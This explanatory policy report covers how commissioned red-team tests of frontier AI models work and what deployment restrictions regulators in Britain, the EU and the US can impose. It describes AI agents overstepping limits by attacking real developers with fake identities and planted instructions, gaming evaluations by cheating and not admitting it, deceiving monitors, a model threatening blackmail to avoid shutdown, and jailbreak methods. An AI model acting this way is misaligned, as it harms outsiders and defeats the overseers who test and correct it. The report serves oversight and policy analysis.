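Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may require some organisations to report AI incidents. The government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how such incidents occur, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The AI minister said the changes would also cover near misses. MPs were still considering the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications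 challenges* (2026).

Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that compulsory reporting would achieve little unless companies also monitored their agents. He cited an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. Testers could shorten such delays if they had a right to warn the victim directly. A confidentiality agreement with the developer might now stop them.

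Uninvited AI testers could also give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, but they should warn the public sooner if criminals are already using it.

A commissioned tester has less freedom, because the contract usually specifies who may publish. If AISI stayed silent about a serious flaw, the testing firm could be sued for revealing it. British whistleblowing law gives the firm's employees some protection. They can report a danger to health or safety to their employer or to certain official bodies, even if their employment contract has a confidentiality clause. They can go to the press only under stricter conditions, for example if they have already raised the matter internally and it is reasonable to go further. The law doesn't protect the firm itself, or any disclosure that is a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

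A red-teaming statute could therefore let testers disclose their findings in stages. If AISI had not published a summary by the deadline, the testers could take their findings to the regulator. If the regulator did nothing within a further 30 days, they could publish a summary that left out working attacks. AISI might have a good reason for delay that the testers don't know about, such as a hospital still repairing its computers. It should be able to ask a judge for more time, but only if it gives the reason and a date when the delay would end.

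## How is a commissioned test run, and what can it prove?

A commissioned test starts from a particular threat. The testers get access to the model, isolate it, attack it, grade the results and then check the developer's fix. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. No public body appears to have completed a compulsory test of a frontier model, so the best guide to the procedure is the voluntary testing by AISI and CAISI.

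### Planning the test

The institute has to give testers a specific question, because nobody can test whether a model is "safe" in general. A team could test, for example, whether the model would help someone with no hacking experience get into a hospital's patient records. If the institute picks the wrong threat, it may not notice its mistake, because the test can still produce a report that looks complete. Later reports of real misuse would be the clearest sign of the mistake. Giving testers some time to follow up anything odd would reduce the risk.

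The developer then provides the model. For the hospital question, the testers need both the version the public will use and one without refusal training. To check that the developer releases the version that was tested, the institute could save the model's answers to a few hundred prompts and repeat the prompts after release. Models often word their answers differently each time, so a changed sentence would be weak evidence of a substitution, but the developer would need to explain a drop in the refusal rate from 90% to 60%.

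The testers also need enough time and computing. An agent works through a task in many steps, and testers usually cap the computing each attempt may use. In 2026 AISI showed that raising these caps changes an agent's measured ability and how fast AI appears to be advancing. Better software around the model can also raise its score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how two weeks of work on one cyber agent's tools and instructions improved its results without any change to the model. To check whether a cap is too low, the institute can ask for results at several caps. If the success rate is still rising at the highest one, the model can probably do more than the test shows.

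Before the attack starts, the testers put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it away from other systems. Agents can learn more from a sandbox than its builders expect. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, working inside a sandbox, had identified the organisation running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that knows it is at AISI has good reason to suspect it is being tested. An agent may also reach systems outside the sandbox, which the institute would see as unexpected network traffic if it was monitoring the network.

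### The attack and the grading

Testers who stop too early can easily mistake a serious flaw for a harmless one. In July 2025 CAISI's experts attacked ChatGPT Agent after an early look at how OpenAI had built it. They found two unknown security flaws but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to attackers. They later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, in an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

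OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. If five out of ten worked, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The exact figure may not matter much to a victim, though, because an attacker with a 50% chance per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

Another outside team, from the research group FAR.AI, spent 40 hours on the same product and found only three partial weaknesses, VentureBeat reports. FAR.AI also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure. The teams may have been looking for different things, but anyone who read only FAR.AI's count would have had too favourable a view of the product. An institute should therefore ask testers for a log of what they tried and for how long, as well as their findings.

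A team that breaks a well-defended model can also save effort by trying the same attack on others. CAISI analysed a large red-teaming competition run with the security firm Gray Swan and found that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way around, according to NIST.

Graders then decide whether each apparent success was real. A chatbot that agrees to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may give instructions that are wrong, or that a novice couldn't follow, so someone who knows the subject has to check them. If two graders working separately often disagree, the institute will know the marking rules are too vague.

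With agents, graders also have to look for cheating, where the agent reaches its goal by a forbidden or unintended route. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, covers cyber tests in which an agent had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI staff used a language model to read the test records. Every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat, for example by looking up the solution online or attacking the software that ran the test. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large effect.

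When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, though AISI could not check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates of cheating could be higher.

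Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. According to NIST, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 and one of OpenAI's o3 solving tasks from a set of 40 by finding the answers online. AISI manually reviews the records behind its published results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but the review is slow. AISI also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An institute would have reason to suspect cheating if an agent reached the answer without completing the steps that should lead to it.

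### The reply, the repair and the retest

The developer should see the findings and be able to try to reproduce them. It may object that the testers switched off defences that protect ordinary users. This objection can be fair, as when OpenAI disabled its account bans for AISI. The institute can answer it by repeating the attack on the complete product. If the developer disputes the result without trying the attack, the institute could ask another team to reproduce it.

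The testers should hold back some of their successful attacks for the retest and write new variations, because a hurried repair may block only the exact prompts in the report. If the reported prompts fail but the others work, the developer has not fixed the underlying fault. The retest should also include harmless requests, to check that the repair doesn't block legitimate users such as a hospital's own security staff, who need help that resembles an attacker's.

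OpenAI's work with AISI shows why several rounds are useful. AISI attacked the monitoring system with universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI then used those jailbreaks to measure and improve the system. AISI also tested the whole product and found settings that let harmful material through without setting off any checks. Testing the model alone would probably have missed these settings. If a serious weakness remains after the retest, a regulator may need to restrict the model's release.

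### How hard is it to break a safeguard?

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

The 40-fold increase in the effort needed comes from comparing just two systems, which AISI does not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to break one of them with a publicly known technique. The other took more than seven hours and a new technique. Those times support the 40-fold figure, but it covers only requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Part of the difference may also be luck, because a published attack happened to work on one system. The comparison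 shows that developers can make attacks much harder, but not that the whole industry has done so.

Defences vary widely even among recent models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI's times for getting past safeguards as five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were barely more robust, and in a public competition capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Test results for one kind of harm are therefore weak evidence about another, and an institute can't assume that a newer model is better defended.

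Even seven hours is only a working day for an expert, though AISI expects a novice to need far longer. The time an expert needs to break a defence is still a useful measure because it shows whether defences are improving, even when every one eventually fails.

### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking within minutes and found that an AI agent had tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July.

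AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in all. To find out the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

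In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve the malicious code, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them run harmful code, and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs were therefore not independent, so nine in 43 is an unreliable guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this.

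AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. In one case, a member of the public distrusted the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

Some tasks were harder than AISI intended, and a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Agents also broke out of the task's limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so these problems don't fully explain their behaviour. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't seen a need to. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents. AISI says it already used such restrictions in its other evaluations, which makes their absence here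 harder to defend.

AISI's report on cheating, published four days before the incident began, describes an earlier warning sign. An agent given an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI strengthened its own systems afterwards, but it had not yet blocked internet access for every agent that might use it against someone else.

AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted other people affected. It also planned an independent review by METR, which matters because an organisation that runs a faulty test shouldn't be the only one to investigate it. By early August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic first responded that the incident showed a need for a wider discussion of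 how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Did the model know its targets were real?

In August, AISI could not say how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. To investigate, its researchers replayed the incident. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they also told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

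The addition did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Mythos 5 would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out. In its reasoning, it mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never simulated targets for real ones. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", because the errors always favoured continuing with the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed similar problems in a range of comparable scenarios.

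Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, 23 October. It restarted the test from a particular point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% measures how often Mythos 5 went ahead once it reached that point, not how often it would attack if it started the task from the beginning. But the gap between the models is large enough to suggest that training can make a real difference.

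Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its generally released models would have flagged the behaviour, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's false reasoning made the attack look harmless. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation of its own actions can fail when that explanation is wrong.

AISI accepts that written reasoning alone can't establish why the model acted as it did. The experiments covered only cyber tests, so nobody knows whether the model would act the same way in other work. This uncertainty matters less for containment, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not stop it. Testers therefore need barriers that work whether or not the agent treats its target as real.

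### What containment requires

Other organisations' sandboxes failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents got round their barriers, while a configuration error gave Claude models internet access. Anthropic traced four such incidents to tests built by one outside partner, which had told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access. Meta said a third party's error let its agent access a real website.

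These cases suggest several precautions for a commissioned test:

- Someone other than the team that built the sandbox should check that it is sealed before the test begins.
- Agents should reach only the outside addresses they need, and those addresses should not let them contact strangers.
- A monitor should watch the test as it runs and be able to stop it.
- Testers should confirm that every task has a permitted solution.
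- Agents working on the same task should not be able to leave each other messages.

AISI has said it will adopt tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Meta promised to get independent checks of its test environments and to use scenarios that don't mention real companies. An institute that commissions private firms would have to inspect each firm's sandbox, because every new test site is another chance for a configuration error.

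An agent tested in a sealed sandbox without internet access may fail at a task that a real attacker, who has access, could finish. Copies of useful websites and software inside the sandbox would help, but testers can't copy the whole internet. The more tightly they seal the sandbox, the less they can infer from a failed attack about what the model could do outside it.

### Why a found flaw is stronger evidence than a clean result

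A model that completes a task in a properly run test can certainly do that task, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, so the result sets a lower limit on its abilities. Failing the test doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because a better prompt, more computing power or another week of work might have changed the outcome.

If a team tries 300 varied prompts and gets no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a million similar prompts could produce 10,000 dangerous answers. This assumes that the 300 prompts resemble what people will really send, and attackers will look for prompts unlike those tested. Small samples can also miss a common problem. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs at AISI. If each run had carried that risk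 independently, a tester who stopped after five would have had roughly a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. It found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by the models tested. It also examined whether models can tell a test from real use, since a model that can might behave well only when tested.

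Developers accept this limit too. In September 2026 OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even a thorough test can become outdated when the developer gives the model new tools or loosens a filter.

Positive findings can also mislead, usually about how likely a danger is. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a model had threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. They had set out to produce that result and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the criticism that followed, including an AISI paper's objection that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. The experiment was good evidence that the model could make the threat, but weak evidence that it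 would do so in a real office. An institute should therefore report what the model did, how often, and how much the testers had to arrange to make it happen.

### Can testing behaviour ever be enough?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of behaviour can show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective throughout the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, however many prompts the testers use.

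The logic is sound, but it applies fully only to a model that hides its misalignment perfectly, and the models AISI has tested often did not. Some revealed in their reasoning that they had noticed a test, and Mythos 5 attacked real people while its testers were recording it. Behavioural tests can therefore catch many misaligned models, but they can't rule out the most deceptive ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept such tests for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently.

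The paper also overstates what the law requires. It includes Article 55 of the EU's AI Act among the rules that call for evidence of such hidden properties, but Article 55 requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks they find, which they can do without proving that no hidden objective exists. The paper's advice to limit the weight that laws give to behavioural evidence is still sensible. A regulator could treat a clean result as grounds for allowing a release under continued monitoring, but not as proof that monitoring is unnecessary.

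Their other remedy is to examine the model's internals. They cite an experiment in which probes, simple programs that read a model's activations, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. False alarms would still be a problem if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones. When AISI tested a larger model on a more complex task, both its probe and its monitor of written output became less accurate.

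Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods can't yet settle the matter alone. The methods are most useful for choosing what to investigate. If a probe gives a warning on a question about hospital software, testers can spend their remaining time on that subject. But testers can use a probe only if the developer gives them access to the model's activations, which most outside testers don't get. The matrix of access and risk in the RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues could help a regulator decide what security to require in return for this access.

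### Assessors inside the company

Testers can also work inside the developer's offices, an approach called embedded evaluation that the AI Office's January workshop will discuss. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this would let outside assessors examine how a company uses its most powerful models internally, which a test of the finished product can't show. Assessors could also read records of ordinary work, where a model is less likely than in a staged test to behave well only because it is being tested.

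The evidence so far comes from two short trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, a good result for one person. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that summer was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research had so many records to examine in six days at OpenAI that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

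Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay permanently, because a company's models and safeguards keep changing. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. They would take serious concerns to the company's board and, if that failed, to the government.

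Working on site helps protect model weights, but assessors may come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, limiting what they take away and making them wait before joining a competitor.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such assessors, and a statute could make those promises binding by extending access orders to the assessors' work. The statute would still need to provide for separate red teams, because watching how a company normally uses its model does not show what a determined attacker could do with it.

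## What restrictions on deployment can follow from a finding?

In the EU, the Commission can respond to a serious finding by requiring the developer to repair, restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine a developer that refuses. British regulators cannot stop a release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out. The US has no statutory procedure for stopping a release either, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline.

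### From a repair to a halt in training

A deployment restriction is a legal limit on releasing or running a model. A regulator may also need to halt training if a model could do harm before its release. No law sets out the whole range of measures, so the evidence and decision-makers in this table are suggestions.

| Measure | What happens | Evidence it should require | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
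| Fix and retest | The developer repairs the fault and testers try again | An attack that testers can repeat | Regulator's staff |
| Extra monitoring | The developer watches for a known kind of misuse | An attack that leaves signs a monitor can spot | Regulator's staff |
| Limited release | Only vetted users get the model | Serious danger in the wrong hands and clear benefits in the right ones | Regulator |
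| Removal of a function | The developer switches off web browsing, for example | A danger that depends on that function | Regulator |
| Ban on publishing weights | People can use the model on the developer's servers but can't download it | A dangerous ability that remains once someone strips out the safeguards | Regulator, with an appeal to a tribunal |
| Delay | The release waits for a fixed period | A serious weakness confirmed by a second team, or missing safety evidence | Regulator, with an appeal to a tribunal |
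| Suspension | A released model goes offline temporarily | A confirmed weakness that people could exploit now, with no quicker remedy | Head of the regulator, with a tribunal hearing within days |
| Recall | The developer withdraws the model and disables existing copies where it can | A serious danger that repairs have failed to remove | Regulator, after a full hearing |
| Halt to training | The developer stops building the model | Evidence that training or internal use is itself dangerous, such as repeated escapes | Regulator, with a court's approval |

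This ranking is approximate, since losing a popular function could cost a company more than a week's delay. In general, the more an order costs and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the evidence should be. But waiting for proof can also allow permanent harm, so a regulator should be able to act on weaker evidence if its order expires quickly.

The restriction should also depend on the kind of jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, according to IT Brief UK. A narrow jailbreak will usually justify only a repair. Even a universal one can't justify suspension by itself. AISI has found one for every system whose safeguards it tested, so suspending every model that has one would take all frontier models off the market. The regulator also needs to know how long the attack took, how much harm the answers could do and whether an attacker could get the same help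 elsewhere.

### What the European Commission can order

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

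The article sets a clearer standard of evidence for measures to reduce a risk than for a recall. It ties risk-reduction measures to the results of an evaluation, but requires only that a recall be necessary and appropriate. The general EU principle of proportionality partly makes up for this, because the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

Before making a request, the European Commission can hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. This would suit a fault with a known fix. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows it to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the closure relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

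Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A flaw that careful testing had missed might therefore justify a recall but not a fine.

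Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read most of the remaining file under strict confidentiality terms. They have no right to the scientific panel's internal documents, so a provider may never learn how the panel debated an alert about its model. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

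Article 93 requests follow a different procedure, which the AI Act borrows from the EU's rules on product safety checks. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, but the decision stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

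### Is the EU's emergency power lawful?

An interim measure is a temporary order that prevents serious harm while a case is undecided. Article 5(3) of the July regulation lets the Commission impose one, such as an order to keep a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The evidence must also point at first sight to a breach of the Act (a prima facie infringement).

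A successful attack would not always meet that last condition, because the Act does not require unbreakable safeguards. The Commission would also need evidence that the developer had neglected a duty, for example by ignoring the same weakness in its own tests.

The bigger problem is that the Commission may not have had the authority to give itself this power. It adopted the regulation as an implementing act, a secondary rule for carrying out a law that the European Parliament and the Council have passed. It relied on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it write detailed rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, nor does the regulation's statement of reasons. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an implementing act may not add to or amend the law it implements, and a power to block a product looks more like an addition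 than a detail of procedure. By contrast, the Digital Services Act itself gives the Commission such a power over online platforms, and it requires each order to have a specified duration.

The Commission can reasonably reply that in *Camera Care* (1980) the Court of Justice allowed it to order interim measures in competition cases, even though the regulation then in force did not mention them, because a final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. It could add that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model indefinitely, so a temporary restriction is the lesser step. But the Court attached conditions, including that the measures be temporary, and Article 5(3) has no time limit and no hearing of its own.

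Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so a developer might ignore one and contest the penalty. Article 5(3) refers only to measures ordered before proceedings open. On a literal reading, the Commission could not order one if a new danger emerged after it had opened a case.

A developer would therefore have a serious chance of getting an interim order annulled. For now, the Commission would be safer making an urgent request under Article 93, since that power comes from the Act itself. Parliament and the Council should eventually write interim measures into the Act, with an expiry date and a prompt hearing.

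### The American order of June 2026

The US case is the clearest example so far of a government restricting a model after someone reported a weakness. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

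In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

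The government disagreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick partly explained the decision in a letter that day, saying that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Fable 5 returned to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted US organisations (News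 Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export officials had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mondaq accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds to worry about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

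The order was also too broad for the evidence Anthropic described. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5. Repairing the safeguards and limiting release to vetted users might have been enough at first. Officials may have had secret intelligence that justified going further, but a judge could have examined it in private. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider "presidential regulation" such as this order less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

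### Three proposals for a power to stop

SCL reports that the British business committee would let a new regulator pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Parliament would still need to decide how long a pause could last and how quickly an appeal must be heard.

California's recommendations of 18 November would give state officials a narrower power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, which would be useful because a developer can't fully comply with an order unless it can find every running copy. Officials could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input, Random Lengths News reports. A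 shutdown could ruin a small company before a court reached an ordinary appeal, so legislators should guarantee a hearing before a judge within days.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed plan from a developer. Under the plan, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow a defined procedure.

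Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to help build the next one, with an exception for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Unlike the other measures, this one would apply without a finding, to give people time to make one.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that obeyed it could still be liable for carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's argument that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone. Thezvi agrees, but doubts that tests and audits will have much effect unless the law specifies what happens when a model fails.

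David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, calls this kind of regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the body meant to police it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he attacked a related proposal for an industry body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" and predicting "pure regulatory capture". DMVs are American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues. Axios reported in December that he had made the same charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan.

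Sacks made a more specific objection in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, and he said this threshold would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because computing gets cheaper and more companies cross a fixed threshold each year. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this problem by proposing an annual review and an eventual move to thresholds based on what models can do, The Decoder reports.

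Some supporters of regulation also fear regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. However, Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, and a power to stop frontier models would affect Anthropic before almost anyone else. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep developers from setting the thresholds, but a much weaker reason to have no thresholds at all.

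Others think the plan is too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. His bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would also pause AI development more generally until the US has safety rules, according to Mondaq.

### What companies have done without an order

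CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that Sacks said in September 2026 that it was up to developers to make their technology safe. Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

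This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release over safety. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. It might have been less willing to accept the same finding from an outsider, and another company could have released the model.

Anthropic went further and moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest training stage, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and barred any new model that advanced the frontier from helping to build its successors for 14 days.

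Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A company that takes them also loses ground when rivals don't follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A legal power to stop releases would matter most for a company unwilling to lose ground, and would also reassure a cautious company that its rivals faced the same limits.

### An invented case: eleven hours to break a safeguard

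Suppose that Parliament has created the regulator the business committee wants, and that a fictional company, Larch AI, plans to release a chatbot called Heron on Monday 6 March 2028. Without safeguards, Heron can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computers. The regulator has already published a threshold for models with that ability, requiring their safeguards to withstand 40 hours of attack by a team of two experts.

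| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 February | A commissioned team starts work |
| Tuesday 15 February | After 11 hours of attack, the team finds a jailbreak that works on 18 of 20 requests. A novice uses the answers to take over a simulated hospital network |
| Thursday 17 February | A second team repeats the attack and finds no public model that gives the same help |
| Friday 18 February | The regulator provisionally bans public release for 28 days, but lets vetted hospital security teams use Heron from 6 March |
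| Friday 25 February | Larch replies that its automatic account bans would stop a real attacker |
| Wednesday 1 March | Testers have repeated the attack with the bans switched on. They lost four accounts but succeeded after 16 hours |
| Monday 6 March | Larch delivers a repaired safeguard for testing, and the vetted teams begin using Heron |
| Thursday 16 March | The retest ends after 40 hours in which both old and new attacks fail |
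| Friday 17 March | The regulator lifts the order and requires Larch to monitor for similar attacks |
| Monday 20 March | Larch releases Heron to the public, two weeks late |

The regulator acts before Larch replies because the release is close and the order lasts only a short time. If the reply had then shown that Larch's account bans raised the time to 45 hours, the regulator should have lifted the order on 1 March, and Heron could have gone on sale on time with the bans in place.

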